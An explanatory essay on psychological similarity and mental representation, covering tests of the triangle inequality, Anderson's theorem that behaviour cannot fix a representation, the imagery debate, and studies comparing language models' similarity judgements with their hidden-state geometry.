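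Tversky and Gati predicted such results for separable attributes. They called this prediction the coincidence hypothesis, because items that coincide on one attribute should seem especially alike. They tested it with house plants, parallelograms, schematic faces and histograms, using classification, inference, recognition errors, and judgements of similarity and dissimilarity. All the studies supported it. The size of the effect depended on how separable the attributes were, how obvious the dimensional structure was, and how easily people could tell the levels of each attribute apart.

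The effect appeared across a range of tasks, so it is unlikely that one way of rating similarity produced it. City-block distance is the borderline case because it makes the two sides of the inequality equal. With evenly spaced levels, unbiased noise alone would make both distances through M look longer in about a quarter of the comparisons, so an experimenter has to show that the effect is systematic. Lee's estimate for rectangles with interior lines, slightly below 1, is in the same direction as Tversky and Gati's results.

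Other experiments give more direct evidence against the assumptions behind the straight axes. *Representations of qualitative and quantitative dimensions* (1982) reports 244 students' judgements of forms and figures. Qualitative attributes were curved relative to quantitative ones, so distances along them could not be simple differences between coordinates. Quantitative attributes also enlarged the differences in qualitative ones, so the contribution of one attribute depended on another. Adding a dimension on which all the items had the same value made them seem more alike, although it adds nothing to a Minkowski distance.

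### Keeping the triangle inequality

Tversky and Gati concluded that separable attributes cannot satisfy both the triangle inequality and segmental additivity. Jäkel and colleagues kept the triangle inequality and gave up additivity. They represent each item as a vector of length 1, chosen so that the dot product of two vectors equals the similarity s of the two items. The squared distance between the vectors is then 1 + 1 − 2s, so the distance is

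√(2 − 2s).

If similarity falls with distance as s = exp(−d), the formula √(2(1 − s)) gives a distance of 1.12 for items one step apart, 1.32 for two steps and 1.38 for three. It can never exceed √2, about 1.41. Two steps therefore come out much shorter than twice one step, and very different items all end up almost equally far apart.

This change alone does not produce the coincidence effect. If d is city-block distance, one step on each attribute and two steps on one attribute both give 1.32. The effect appears if the analyst applies the formula to each attribute separately and then combines the results. Adding them gives 2.25 for one step on each attribute, compared with 1.32 for two steps on one. Combining them with the Euclidean rule gives √(1.12² + 1.12²) = 1.59, which is also more than 1.32.

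In this version, each attribute follows a curve through a space with extra dimensions. Tversky and Gati's results therefore count against Minkowski distances on straight attribute axes, but they do not exclude every Euclidean representation. An analyst who accepts curved attributes has to justify the extra dimensions, because a space with enough dimensions can fit any ranking.

### A triangle inequality for similarities

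Other researchers have tested the triangle inequality directly by assuming a curve. Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, combined it with the exponential curve. Adding distances then corresponds to multiplying similarities, so for any three items

s(A, C) ≥ s(A, B) × s(B, C).

If similarity falls exponentially with distance, and A and B have a similarity of 0.8 while B and C have a similarity of 0.7, then by the triangle inequality A and C should have a similarity of at least 0.56. A Gaussian curve lowers that minimum to 0.32, so the same judgements may violate the inequality under the exponential curve but satisfy it under the Gaussian.

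Yearsley and colleagues chose 40 sets of three items that they thought likely to violate the rule. One was Tversky's example of Jamaica, Cuba and Russia, in which Cuba resembles Jamaica in location and Russia in politics. Participants rated each pair on a scale from 1 to 9, which Yearsley and colleagues converted to a scale from 0 to 1. They kept data from 191 people who had rated countries and 197 who had rated other items. If all combinations of ratings were equally likely, 25 per cent would violate the rule.

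Violations were significantly more common than this in 4 of the 19 sets of countries and 10 of the 21 other sets. For Jamaica, Cuba and Russia, 41.4 per cent of participants violated the rule, and for razor, knife and fork 59.4 per cent did. Yearsley and colleagues also ran the analysis without ratings that made a violation impossible. Violations were then significantly more common in 14 of the 21 other sets, but in only 3 sets of countries, which is not significantly more sets than chance would produce.

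The test depends on where the rating scale places zero similarity. Suppose a participant gives the pairs AB and BC a rating of 4 and the pair AC a rating of 2. The rescaled similarities are 0.375, 0.375 and 0.125, which violate the rule because 0.375 × 0.375 is 0.141, more than 0.125. But if the lowest rating meant a similarity of 0.1 instead of 0, the similarities would be 0.4375, 0.4375 and 0.2125, and the rule would hold because 0.4375 × 0.4375 is 0.191, less than 0.2125. Larger violations are harder to attribute to the choice of zero point.

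People may also change what they attend to between comparisons. If they give most weight to location when comparing Jamaica with Cuba and to politics when comparing Cuba with Russia, each judgement can fit an ordinary distance even though the three together break the rule. A violation is therefore stronger evidence against one fixed map than against spatial representations in general. Yearsley and colleagues reply that this account explains violations only after the fact unless it can predict the weights independently. They prefer a model based on the mathematics of quantum theory, in which comparing items can involve different regions of a space.

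### What ranks can reject

Some tests assume neither a curve nor a meaningful zero. Victor, Aguilar and Waraich (2025), in *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments*, use data on how often people judge one of two items to be more like a reference item. They assume only that people choose the item nearer to the reference more than half the time.

Suppose people usually choose Y over Z as more like X, X over Y as more like Z, and Z over X as more like Y. If distance were the same in both directions, XY would be shorter than XZ, XZ shorter than YZ, and YZ shorter than XY. This is impossible, so these choices would rule out every Minkowski exponent. With four or more items, a longer cycle can produce the same contradiction even if no set of three does.

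Victor and colleagues also derive separate tests for ultrametric and additive trees. If the items form an ultrametric tree, then for any three items, people should choose the two closest equally often when the third is the reference. Choices that fail the test for additive trees also rule out a one-dimensional map, because a line is a special case of an additive tree.

These tests do not estimate the exponent. Victor and colleagues prove that any choices compatible with a symmetric distance are also compatible with a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Tversky and Gati could reject more distance functions from ranks because they also assumed that each attribute was a straight line along which distances add.

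### Why a mind might use either distance

Shepard's theory of generalisation gives a reason to expect exponents near 1 or 2 before anyone collects judgements. The reason comes from what he called consequential regions, such as the region of berries that are safe to eat, and how their extents along different dimensions vary together.

The earlier example, with possible lengths of 2, 4 and 10, extends to two dimensions. Suppose the region is a rectangle containing one berry the animal knows to be safe, and a second berry differs from the first by 3 on each dimension. A side of length 2, 4 or 10 covers that difference with probability 0, 0.25 or 0.7, and the average is 0.317. The table shows the probability that the rectangle covers both differences, and the distance exponent that would give the same probability with an exponential curve.

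| How the two lengths are related | Probability | Matching r |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (2 with 2, 4 with 4, 10 with 10) | 0.184 | 1.8 |
| Unrelated | 0.100 | 1.0 |
| Opposed (2 with 10, 4 with 4, 10 with 2) | 0.021 | 0.57 |

When the lengths are unrelated, the two probabilities multiply, so the exponential curve gives city-block distance exactly. When they are equal, a region long enough on one dimension is also long enough on the other. The animal then generalises more widely to berries that differ on both, and the result is close to Euclidean distance. Lee notes that correlations from −1 to +1 correspond to exponents from 0 to 2, which is one of his reasons for not considering larger exponents. The theory therefore allows exponents below 1, as in Tversky and Gati's results, if regions that are long on one dimension tend to be short on the other.

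But to predict the exponent for a new pair of attributes, a researcher would have to know how the extents of natural kinds vary along them, and whether the animal's judgements reflect that variation. Without those measurements, the theory can supply a starting assumption for a Bayesian analysis, but it can't replace the judgements. An exponent near 1 also does not confirm that the extents are unrelated, because city-block distance would also result if, for example, the animal counted the features on which items differ.

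In *Discrimination and Generalization in Identification and Classification*, Shepard (1986) acknowledged that Nosofsky's results appeared to contradict both the exponential curve and city-block distance for separable dimensions. Nosofsky's data favoured a Gaussian curve and Euclidean distance instead. Given the similarities when each of two attributes changes alone, both combinations predict the same similarity when the two change together. The case against city-block distance in those data therefore depends on the case against the exponential curve, which requires comparisons among several levels of the same attribute.

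## Can behaviour of any kind determine a representation?

Behaviour alone cannot determine a representation, because every prediction about behaviour comes from a representation combined with the processes that use it. The psychologist John Anderson (1978) proved that a theorist can replace one representation with a very different one and still predict the same behaviour, as long as the processes change to match. The proof covers similarity judgements, reaction times, errors and every other response.

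Anderson was writing about mental imagery. Some psychologists held that a person who imagines a chessboard uses something like a picture, an array of points in space. Others, including Anderson in his earlier work, held that she uses propositions, abstract statements that can be true or false, such as "the knight attacks the king". Each side cited experiments in its favour. Anderson argued that the experiments supported particular processes, and that either side could combine those processes with its own representation.

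### Changing the representation and the processes together

In Anderson's framework, an encoding E turns a stimulus S into an internal representation I, a transformation T turns I into another representation J, and a decoding D turns J into a response R.

A rival theory uses a different kind of representation. A map f pairs each of the original representations with one of the rival's. It is one-to-one, so its inverse f⁻¹ recovers the original, and a computer could carry out both. The rival encodes S as f(I), and its processes are

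T* = f ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹ and D* = D ∘ f⁻¹.

These formulas run from right to left. T* converts the rival's representation back into the original kind, applies T, and converts the result into the rival's kind again. The conversions cancel at each stage:

T*(f(I)) = f(T(f⁻¹(f(I)))) = f(T(I)) = f(J),

D*(f(J)) = D(f⁻¹(f(J))) = D(J) = R.

Both theories therefore predict the same response to S. The same reasoning works for any number of steps. It also covers steps that combine several stimuli, because Anderson counts a combination of representations as another representation.

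The rival passes through one state for each state of the original, so the two theories also predict the same reaction times if their corresponding steps take the same amount of time. If T takes 10 milliseconds, the rival has to convert, transform and convert back within 10 milliseconds. Anderson assumed that the rival's operations could be fast enough, and noted that better knowledge of the brain might rule this out.

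The rival must also keep every distinction the original makes. Suppose one theory represents the width and height of a rectangle and another represents only its area. A 2 by 6 rectangle and a 3 by 4 rectangle both have an area of 12, so the area theory encodes them identically. If a volunteer consistently responds to them differently, the area theory can't reproduce those responses with any choice of T* and D*. The theory with width and height can mimic the area theory, however, because its processes can multiply the two numbers. Two theories can mimic each other only if they make the same distinctions.

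### Rotating a letter

Anderson illustrated the proof with an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, in which people saw a tilted letter and decided whether it was normal or a mirror image. They took longer the farther the letter was from upright, as if they were turning a picture of it in their heads.

In the picture model, the encoding copies the letter onto a grid of 1s and 0s. The transformation rotates the grid in small steps until the letter is upright. The decoding compares the grid with a stored upright letter and outputs "yes" if they match closely enough.

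The propositional model describes the letter R as a list of six lines, with their lengths, the angles between them, and the direction of each important point from the middle of the stem. In the table, the directions for the upright R are Anderson's, and the other two columns follow from them. Directions are in degrees, measured anticlockwise from a line pointing right.

| Point | Upright R | R tilted 60° anticlockwise | Mirror image of R |
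|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the stem | 90 | 150 | 90 |
| End of the top bar | 63 | 123 | 117 |
| End of the middle bar | 0 | 60 | 180 |
| Foot of the stem | 270 | 330 | 270 |
| Foot of the leg | 315 | 15 | 225 |

Taken literally, T* would draw the letter from the list, rotate the drawing and then describe it again. But rotation changes only the directions, and by the same amount for every point, so the propositional model can skip the drawing and subtract, say, 10 degrees from each direction at every step. The tilted R is upright after six steps in both models. If each step takes 20 milliseconds, both predict 120 milliseconds of rotation.

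The propositional model then compares its list with a stored list for an upright R. Its measure of mismatch need not agree exactly with the picture model's, because a letter and its mirror image differ greatly by both measures. Anderson noted that the two measures would have to agree more closely if people had to distinguish nearly identical shapes, and the proof guarantees that a theorist can make them agree.

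Stephen Kosslyn and James Pomerantz had objected that a propositional system should find a half turn especially easy, because it could exchange left with right and up with down, whereas people take longer over a half turn than over a turn of 45 degrees. Anderson replied that a computer can also rotate a grid by 180 degrees with no more work than by 1 degree. Both models therefore need the extra assumption that rotation is gradual. Pylyshyn (1979) criticised Anderson's general argument but agreed that it is easy to devise a propositional model with the same reaction times.

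### Edges and volumes

For similarity judgements, f changes the coordinates of the items, and the new distance function undoes the change before it measures anything:

d*(u, v) = d(f⁻¹(u), f⁻¹(v)).

Suppose a volunteer compares wooden cubes with edges of 1, 3 and 4 centimetres. One researcher says that she represents edge length and subtracts one length from the other. Another says that she represents volume, which gives the cubes coordinates of 1, 27 and 64. The second researcher can match the first's distances exactly by assuming that the volunteer subtracts the cube roots of the volumes.

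| Pair of cubes | Difference in edge | Difference in cube root of volume | Difference in volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm and 3 cm | 2 | 2 | 26 |
| 3 cm and 4 cm | 1 | 1 | 37 |
| 1 cm and 4 cm | 3 | 3 | 63 |

The volume researcher could even number the cubes in any order, as long as no two cubes have the same number. His distance function would then be a table that gives the original distance for each pair of numbers. If the distance function is unrestricted, he can learn from the judgements only which cubes the volunteer treats differently.

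The question becomes meaningful again if both researchers must measure distance as the plain difference between coordinates. The edge theory then predicts that the 3-centimetre cube is more similar to the 4-centimetre cube than to the 1-centimetre cube, and the volume theory predicts the opposite. A single reliable judgement decides between them, as long as similarity decreases with distance.

Similarly, limiting the distance function to the Minkowski family excludes most of the rivals that Anderson's construction produces. A few remain because their compensating distance functions belong to the family. For example, dominance distance on area and shape gives exactly the same distances as city-block distance on width and height. Rivals also remain if psychological size is logarithmic. The logarithm of a cube's volume is three times the logarithm of its edge, so a theory that uses volume and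 one that uses edge length differ only in the scale of the map, and the question of which is represented has no answer even under this restriction.

The fit cannot justify such a restriction. The experiments on separable and integral dimensions give the restriction some support, but they depend on their own assumptions.

### Hayes-Roth's five objections

Two critics, one of them Frederick Hayes-Roth, replied to Anderson in the journal that had published his paper. *Distinguishing theories of representation* (Hayes-Roth, 1978), the RAND Corporation's version of the reply, argues that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions and identifies five fallacies.

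The first claim is that behavioural data cannot distinguish alternative models. Anderson's claim is narrower. He accepts that experiments can refute a representation combined with its processes, and his theorem shows only that when one combination fits the data, some other combination will always fit the data as well. In his abstract, however, he says that it will not be possible to establish whether a representation is pictorial or propositional without decisive physiological data. Hayes-Roth disputes this conclusion.

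Hayes-Roth also rejects the assumption that an invertible function relates the corresponding states of rival theories. This is the most damaging objection, because the proof needs such a function. In the letter example, the list of lines can reproduce the grid if the letters are clean and made from a few types of line. If one R has a stray dot beside it, the grid records the dot but the list may not. Testing whether people remember the dot could then distinguish the two models. A defender of propositions can restore the function by adding a statement about the dot, but this changes the theory of representation.

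Another objection is that propositional models do not deserve equal credibility just because they can account for data that supported image models. A theory that predicted a result seems to deserve more credit than one adjusted afterwards to fit it. Anderson had anticipated this objection. He argued that image theorists had often chosen predictions that seemed intuitively plausible, without deriving them rigorously from the representation. When they did derive a prediction, they also relied on assumptions about processes, so its success supported the image and those assumptions together.

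The fourth alleged fallacy is that propositional descriptions make parsimonious models. Anderson acknowledged that the theorem does not support this claim, although he found the propositional model of letter rotation more plausible than the picture model.

Finally, Hayes-Roth denies that image models must be fully explicit before they can support research. Anderson had complained that image theorists would not say precisely what an image was. Work by Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979) supports Hayes-Roth. They began by loosely comparing images to displays on a cathode-ray tube, which suggested that longer distances across an image should take longer to scan. People who had memorised a map of an island with seven objects did take longer to scan between objects that were farther apart. Distance had no effect when people only had to decide whether an object was on the map, without having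 to consult their image of it.

Hayes-Roth concludes that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively, and that analogue image models appear to have such differences. This is compatible with the theorem if the processes stay the same when the representation changes. The dispute is about how freely a theorist may change those processes.

### Pylyshyn's stronger kind of equivalence

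The other critic, Zenon Pylyshyn, favoured propositions but rejected the claim that nobody could settle the question. He restates his case against such claims in *Rules and Representations* (1988). He calls two theories weakly equivalent if their mechanisms give the same output for every input. Strong equivalence also requires that they reach the output by the same cognitive steps, using the same rules and representations.

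Reaction times show the difference. Suppose one theory calculates a response time from an equation, while another predicts it from the number of operations the mind performs. Both may give 120 milliseconds for the tilted R. Pylyshyn says psychologists would prefer the theory that counts operations, because it explains the time as a consequence of the processing.

This objection works against a rival that only reproduces a list of responses and times, but less well against the theorem, in which the rival takes one step for each step of the original. Six rotations of a grid correspond to six changes to a list, so counting steps cannot distinguish the grid from the list. A psychologist would need to know whether the mind can change all the directions in the list in one basic operation, and whether it can rotate a grid in one.

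Pylyshyn calls the mind's built-in basic operations its functional architecture. As Kosslyn and colleagues explain his proposal, a basic operation should work the same way internally even when a person's other cognitive processes change. If people scan a mental image more slowly because of something they believe, the scanning time does not directly reveal a built-in property of the image.

An experiment by Charles Richman and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. People memorised a map with two roads of equal length, one with a sign marked 80 miles and the other with a sign marked 20 miles. They took longer to scan the road marked 80 miles in their mental image. Kosslyn and colleagues accept that people can alter their scanning times in this way, but deny that this explains the usual effect of distance. They point out that doing long division would also slow people's scanning, but that this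 would not show that arithmetic causes the usual effect. Their own participants usually did not guess the purpose of the experiments, and the effect of distance was as strong in those who did not guess as in those who did.

*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* takes up the same problem for computer models of the mind. It argues that if two programs produce the same behaviour, evidence for one over the other has to be indirect evidence about the states between input and output. It identifies comparisons of complexity, such as which problems take people longer to solve, as the main evidence that Pylyshyn proposes, and questions how much they can settle.

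### Anderson's answer and the wider dispute

Anderson answered both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979). His original paper already responds to the complaint that rival theories with matching steps are hardly rivals. There he agreed that the difference between them becomes almost meaningless, and took this as support for his view. He argued that, at a useful level of abstraction, a system with pictures and one with propositions need not behave differently.

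Pylyshyn thinks that a real difference remains. Physicists can write the same laws of mechanics in Newton's form or Hamilton's. They do not ask which form the planets use, because neither form implies anything about symbols inside a planet. But psychologists who say that a person uses a picture or a proposition are making a claim about what is inside her. Pylyshyn argues that this claim can be true or false even if nobody yet knows how to test it and some other theory might also fit the data.

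In any science, another theory might fit the same data. The theorem adds a method for building that other theory, which works for any behavioural experiment, including ones nobody has run. It also shows why more than one representation can fit. Psychologists want to know the representation separately from the processes that use it, but behavioural experiments test the two together. Processes have a similar problem, because two different processes can mimic each other if the theorist changes the encoding and decoding around them, as Anderson points out in a footnote.

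The recipe alone gives no reason to believe the rival. Kosslyn and colleagues dismiss the proof as uninteresting because adding an operation and its inverse to a theory merely makes it less parsimonious. This is a fair criticism of the rival that converts a list into a grid at every step. Between two steps, the conversion to a list and the conversion back to a grid cancel, so the system could skip both and keep the grid, which is the representation the rival was supposed to replace. The criticism does not apply to the model that changes the directions without drawing anything. For that model, the argument has to be about whether the shortcut is plausible.

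Behaviour can still refute many theories. Anderson notes that an experiment that refutes a model also refutes every equivalent model. People take longer to find parts of an animal when they imagine it small, and one propositional explanation was that they activate fewer entries from a list of the animal's properties. If the list starts with the most closely associated properties, people should find a cat's claws faster than its head, because claws are more closely associated with cats. Kosslyn and colleagues report that people who used an image found the head faster, while people without imagery instructions verified the claws faster. This counts against the proposed list and its order of search. A propositional theorist can make the order depend on size, but then has to explain why it changes only when people use imagery.

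### Whether simplicity and timing can decide

Kosslyn and colleagues argue that the propositional model of letter rotation does not need to rotate anything. It lists the letter's orientation separately from the relations between its parts, so the system could compare those relations and ignore the orientation. In a picture, shape and orientation are inseparable, so a system that matches pictures has to turn the letter upright first.

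Anderson's list needs a little more than this to distinguish an R from its mirror image, because lengths and ordinary angles are the same in both. The directions differ, but the system can compare them without rotating the letter. Subtracting the direction of the end of the top bar from that of the top of the stem gives 27 degrees for an R at any tilt and −27 degrees for its mirror image. A system using the list could therefore distinguish them immediately, and the propositional model needs rotation only to account for the rise in people's reaction times with tilt. That is a good reason to prefer the picture model, though it does not refute the propositional one.

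Kosslyn and colleagues also propose a test based on image size. Their program rotates an image by working through the cells of a grid, so larger images should take longer to rotate, and the difference should grow with the angle of rotation. The table illustrates this with square images and steps of 10 degrees.

| Representation | Updates for 60° | Updates for 120° |
|---|---|---|
| Grid of 10 by 10 cells | 600 | 1,200 |
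| Grid of 20 by 20 cells | 2,400 | 4,800 |
| List of five directions, any size | 30 | 60 |

Kosslyn and colleagues reported that their early data pointed towards the predicted effect. The effect would favour their model over the simple list, but a propositional theorist could explain it by assuming that each step takes longer when the lines are longer. A picture theorist could explain the absence of an effect by assuming that the brain updates every cell at once. Timing data can therefore distinguish between two fully specified models, but they can distinguish between representations only if there are independent limits on the processes.

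Processing effort raises the same difficulty, because which representation takes less effort to use depends on the available tools. Kosslyn and Pomerantz compared a map of cities with a chart of the distances between them. They thought the map was better for checking whether three cities lie on a straight line, and the chart for finding the total length of a journey. Anderson replied that the chart also answers the first question, because three cities lie on a line if two of the distances add up to the third. Someone with a string marked in miles could measure the journey on the map.

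Anderson thought that simplicity and efficiency might establish how many kinds of representation people have, but not what the kinds are. Even then, the two criteria supported different numbers. One abstract code for words and pictures would be simplest, because the same psychological laws could cover both. But separate codes for abstract, spatial and verbal information would be more efficient, by analogy with the programming language INTERLISP. It had separate structures for lists, arrays and strings because some computations were very slow when everything was stored as a list.

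The experimental evidence was also mixed. Anderson and a colleague had found that faces and verbal descriptions interfered with memory in similar ways, which is consistent with a single code. Cooper and Peter Podgorny found that people recognised polygons with 24 points as quickly as polygons with 6. If matching words does slow down with complexity, a single code could explain the difference only if it worked inefficiently on verbal material. But Anderson pointed out that the wrong answers for complex polygons had more points out of place, so people could reject them while remembering a smaller share of the shape.

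### Evidence from the brain

Anderson made an exception for decisive physiological evidence. If researchers found a grid of data on the surface of the brain that corresponded to a picture of the imagined object, he thought it would be unreasonable to doubt that the grid was there. He considered this possible in principle but unlikely. The evidence of his time was much less direct. Damage to the right hemisphere tends to impair spatial tasks and damage to the left tends to impair verbal ones, but this would also happen if the brain stored propositions about pictures on the right and propositions about words on the left.

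In *Seeing and Visualizing*, Pylyshyn gives biological evidence no special authority. He discusses an experiment on vision, not imagery, in which monkeys looked at a pattern of flashing lights and a radioactive tracer later revealed a distorted copy of the pattern on their visual cortex. He argues that even if a picture appeared on the cortex while someone imagined an object, researchers would still have to show that it explained the person's performance. Pylyshyn (2002) maintains that even if all the claims about the brain were true, they would not establish that mental images are picture-like.

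His objection narrows Anderson's exception. A brain measurement can reveal a pattern that behaviour leaves open, but the pattern is part of the representation only if later processes use it. Interfering with the pattern tests this more directly than recording it does. In 1999, Kosslyn and colleagues found that magnetic stimulation of the primary visual cortex made people worse at an imagery task. Pylyshyn objects that they did not include a similar task without imagery, so the stimulation may have impaired performance more generally.

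## How closely do a language model's similarity answers match its internal states?

A language model's similarity answers match its internal states only moderately, and how well they match depends on the task and on where in the network researchers look. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of activations for every token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. Anyone who runs an openly released model can record all of these vectors and ask the model as many questions as they like. They can therefore check its answers directly against its states, with a level of access that psychologists have never had to a person's brain.

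### Two tasks with the same 5,000 nouns

In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. All eight were instruction-tuned, meaning their developers had trained them further to follow requests. The models did two tasks with the same 5,000 common English nouns, in more than 17.5 million trials.

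In the forced-choice task, a model received a cue word and 16 candidates and had to pick the two "most similar or closely related" to the cue. For each cue, the researchers shuffled the other 4,999 nouns and divided them into 313 groups, so each one was a candidate for that cue exactly once. The instructions gave an example in which the right answers for "dog" were "cat" and "leash". A leash is associated with a dog but not much like one, so the task measures association as well as similarity.

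In the free-association task, the researchers gave the model only the cue and asked for five single words. They repeated this 126 times per cue, with some randomness so that the answers could vary.

| | Forced choice | Free association |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in total | 12.52 million | 5.04 million |
| Responses per cue and model | 626 | 630 |
| Different usable words per cue, on average | about 610 | about 22 |

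For each task, Schiekiera and colleagues made a table of counts for each model, with a row for each cue and a column for each response. They measured the similarity of two cues by the cosine of their rows, which is the dot product of the rows divided by the product of their lengths. The similarity of "dog" and "wolf" therefore depends on how many of the same words the model picks for both, not on whether it picks "wolf" when the cue is "dog". If a model picks 626 words for each of two cues and 313 of them are the same, the cosine of the raw counts is 313/626 = 0.5. Random picking would give about 78 shared words and a cosine of 0.125.

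Before taking the cosines, they reduced the weight of responses that a model gives to almost every cue. The weight is the logarithm of how many times more often a response follows a cue than its overall frequency predicts, with negative values set to zero. In forced choice, a word the model picks for 50 of the 5,000 cues gets a weight of log(5,000/50) = 4.6, while a word it picks for 2,500 gets 0.7.

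To build the internal table, they put each noun into a text and recorded its hidden state after every layer. They subtracted the average vector of all the nouns, because hidden states tend to share a common direction that makes unrelated words look alike, and then took the cosine for each pair of nouns. They compared the two tables by correlating their entries for 500,000 of the roughly 12.5 million pairs, a method called representational similarity analysis.

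### A correlation of 0.43

Across all models, layers and kinds of text, the mean correlation with hidden-state similarity was 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association. The table compares these with three references that don't use the model's answers: the average hidden-state similarities of the other seven models, FastText (a set of fixed word vectors learned from web text) and BERT (an older language model). The last two columns show how many of a noun's nearest neighbours by hidden state are also among its nearest neighbours by the measure being compared.

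| Compared with the model's hidden states | Mean correlation | Shared among 5 nearest | Shared among 200 nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states of the other seven models | 0.74 | 51% | 56% |
| Forced-choice answers | 0.43 | 20% | 29% |
| FastText | 0.20 | 15% | 21% |
| Free-association answers | 0.18 | 18% | below 18% |
| BERT | 0.11 | 16% | 19% |

A correlation of 0.43 means that a straight-line fit to the forced-choice similarities explains about 18 per cent of the variance in the hidden-state similarities. Schiekiera and colleagues point out that this correlation is roughly 58 per cent of the one achieved by the other models' hidden states (0.74). Forced choice explains about a third as much variance as those hidden states do.

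However, the answers are far from random. If a researcher used forced choice to list a noun's five nearest neighbours, one of the five would be right on average. Random guessing would get one neighbour right in every 200 such lists. If the researcher listed the 200 nearest neighbours instead, 58 would be right, compared with 8 by chance.

Free association does almost as well as forced choice for the five nearest neighbours, even though its overall correlation is much lower. This is because each cue has only about 22 different responses, so two unrelated nouns usually have none in common and get a similarity of zero. Free association might show that a hammer is like a chisel, but it would give a hammer and a tulip the same score as a hammer and a whale. This lowers the correlation, which depends on all pairs of nouns, because most pairs are unrelated. Forced choice also provides information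 about weak relationships, because the model has to pick two words even when none of the 16 fits well.

Schiekiera and colleagues explain the gap between the tasks in essentially this way. They also found that the free-association table matched the hidden states better after they compressed it to fewer dimensions, which suppresses rare responses. The low correlation of 0.18 therefore reflects how little the task measures about most pairs, and does not show that the model uses a different representation when it associates freely.

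The match was also closer for more common words, rising from 0.37 for the least frequent third of the nouns to 0.47 for the most frequent third. The advantage of forced choice over free association was about 0.30 for abstract categories, such as feelings and attributes, and about half that or less for plants, animals and food.

### Why other models' internals predict better

Seven other models reveal more about a model's hidden states than its own answers do, partly because of how the researchers measured each one. The other models' similarities are averaged over all their layers, more than 200 tables in all, which removes much of what is peculiar to any one of them. They also come from hidden states recorded in the same texts and compared by the same formula as the model's own. A forced choice records only whether a word was among the best two of 16, so it discards most of the detail in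 what the model computed.

Separately trained models share much of their geometry. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, review evidence for this shared structure across models of text, images and sound, and in recordings of brain activity. They reject the conclusion that the models have therefore discovered a fundamental level of reality, because the shared structure could also come from the algorithms, from the way human brains process information, or from the fact that all the data come from people living on Earth.

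Shared geometry makes a correlation of 0.43 harder to interpret for a researcher who has only a model's answers, because the answers might match the hidden states only because both resemble what almost any language model would produce. Schiekiera and colleagues tested whether the answers improve a prediction of the hidden states that already uses the other models. They fitted a regression on pairs drawn from 4,000 of the nouns and tested it on all 499,500 pairs of the remaining 1,000. FastText, BERT and the other models' hidden states together explained 56.9 per cent of the variance in the new pairs. Adding the answers from both tasks raised this to 58.7 per cent.

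The paper reports that R², the share of variance explained, rose by an average of 0.022 for forced choice and 0.002 for free association. But the overall figures, 0.569 and 0.587, differ by only 0.018, and the appendix repeats all of these numbers with no explanation for the mismatch. On either figure, the model's own answers add about two percentage points. When the researchers did not subtract the average vector from the hidden states, the reported gain for forced choice fell to 0.004.

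The gain is small even though the models' answers differ. A classifier given a noun's forced-choice similarities to 1,000 other nouns identified which of the eight models they came from 99.96 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. With free association, it was right 58.7 per cent of the time. Each model's choices are therefore distinctive, but most of what distinguishes them does not help predict the model's hidden-state similarities.

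Some of the differences may come from how the models handle the task. Before the researchers asked for corrections, one model followed the forced-choice rules in 62 per cent of trials and another in 97 per cent. As Anderson's argument implies, a table of choices does not separate such differences in process from differences in representation.

### The layer and the surrounding text

A language model's hidden state for a word is a vector that changes from layer to layer and depends on the text before the word. Schiekiera and colleagues therefore recorded each noun's hidden states in four kinds of text.

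| Text containing the noun | Forced choice | Free association | Other models' hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 50 ordinary sentences | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| "What is the meaning of the word …?" | 0.43 | 0.18 | about 0.8 |
| Instructions for either task | 0.46 | 0.20 | about 0.8 |

When a prompt focused on the noun, the forced-choice answers matched the hidden states best about 30 per cent of the way through the network, around layer 10 of 32. With ordinary sentences, the best match came about 72 per cent of the way through, around layer 23. The mean correlation over layers ranged from 0.08 for a Qwen model with ordinary sentences to 0.55 for a Gemma model with the forced-choice instructions.

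A researcher could therefore report a strong or a weak match from the same kind of experiment by choosing the model, the text and the layer. Averaging over all the layers avoids picking the most favourable one, but it includes layers that may have little to do with the answer. The researchers also left the list of candidates out of the forced-choice instructions when they recorded the hidden states. The comparison therefore didn't use the states from which the model made its choices, and those states might match the choices more closely.

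The text also affects how much the answers can add. The largest regression gain that the paper singles out, 0.159, was for the Gemma model with ordinary sentences. The other models' hidden states are less predictive in that condition, which leaves more for the answers to explain.

### Dimensions recovered from answers

Several studies use a model's choices to recover the dimensions of its representation. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the odd-one-out task to ChatGPT-3.5, which read descriptions of the objects, and to Gemini Pro Vision, which saw pictures. They collected 4.7 million judgements from each model on the 1,854 THINGS objects and analysed them with SPoSE, the method that looks for sparse, non-negative dimensions in people's choices.

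Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for each model. Predictions stopped improving at about 60 dimensions, and they chose 66 to match the published human result, so the match is not independent evidence that models and people use the same number of dimensions.

| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of new choices | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Best possible, given inconsistent answers | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
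| Dimensions with a close human counterpart | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | |

Many of the dimensions were easy to name, such as animals, food and vehicles. People also had dimensions for red, white and black that neither model had, while the models had narrower categories, such as vegetables, livestock and headwear. These findings describe how the models choose. ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini are closed models, so outside researchers can't record their hidden states, and the 4.7 million judgements don't show whether either network computes a value for "food" at any layer. The paper's comparisons with brain scans don't show this either, because they relate human brain activity to dimensions fitted to the models' choices.

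Du and colleagues compared answers with internal vectors in two open models, using 48 of the objects. The similarities from Llama 3.1's answers had a correlation of 0.55 with the cosine similarities between its hidden states. For Qwen2-VL, which takes images, the correlation was 0.38. Qwen2-VL's answers also matched human judgements much more closely than its internal vectors did, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.42. In Llama, the correlations with human judgements were about equal, at 0.51 for the answers and 0.49 for the internal vectors.

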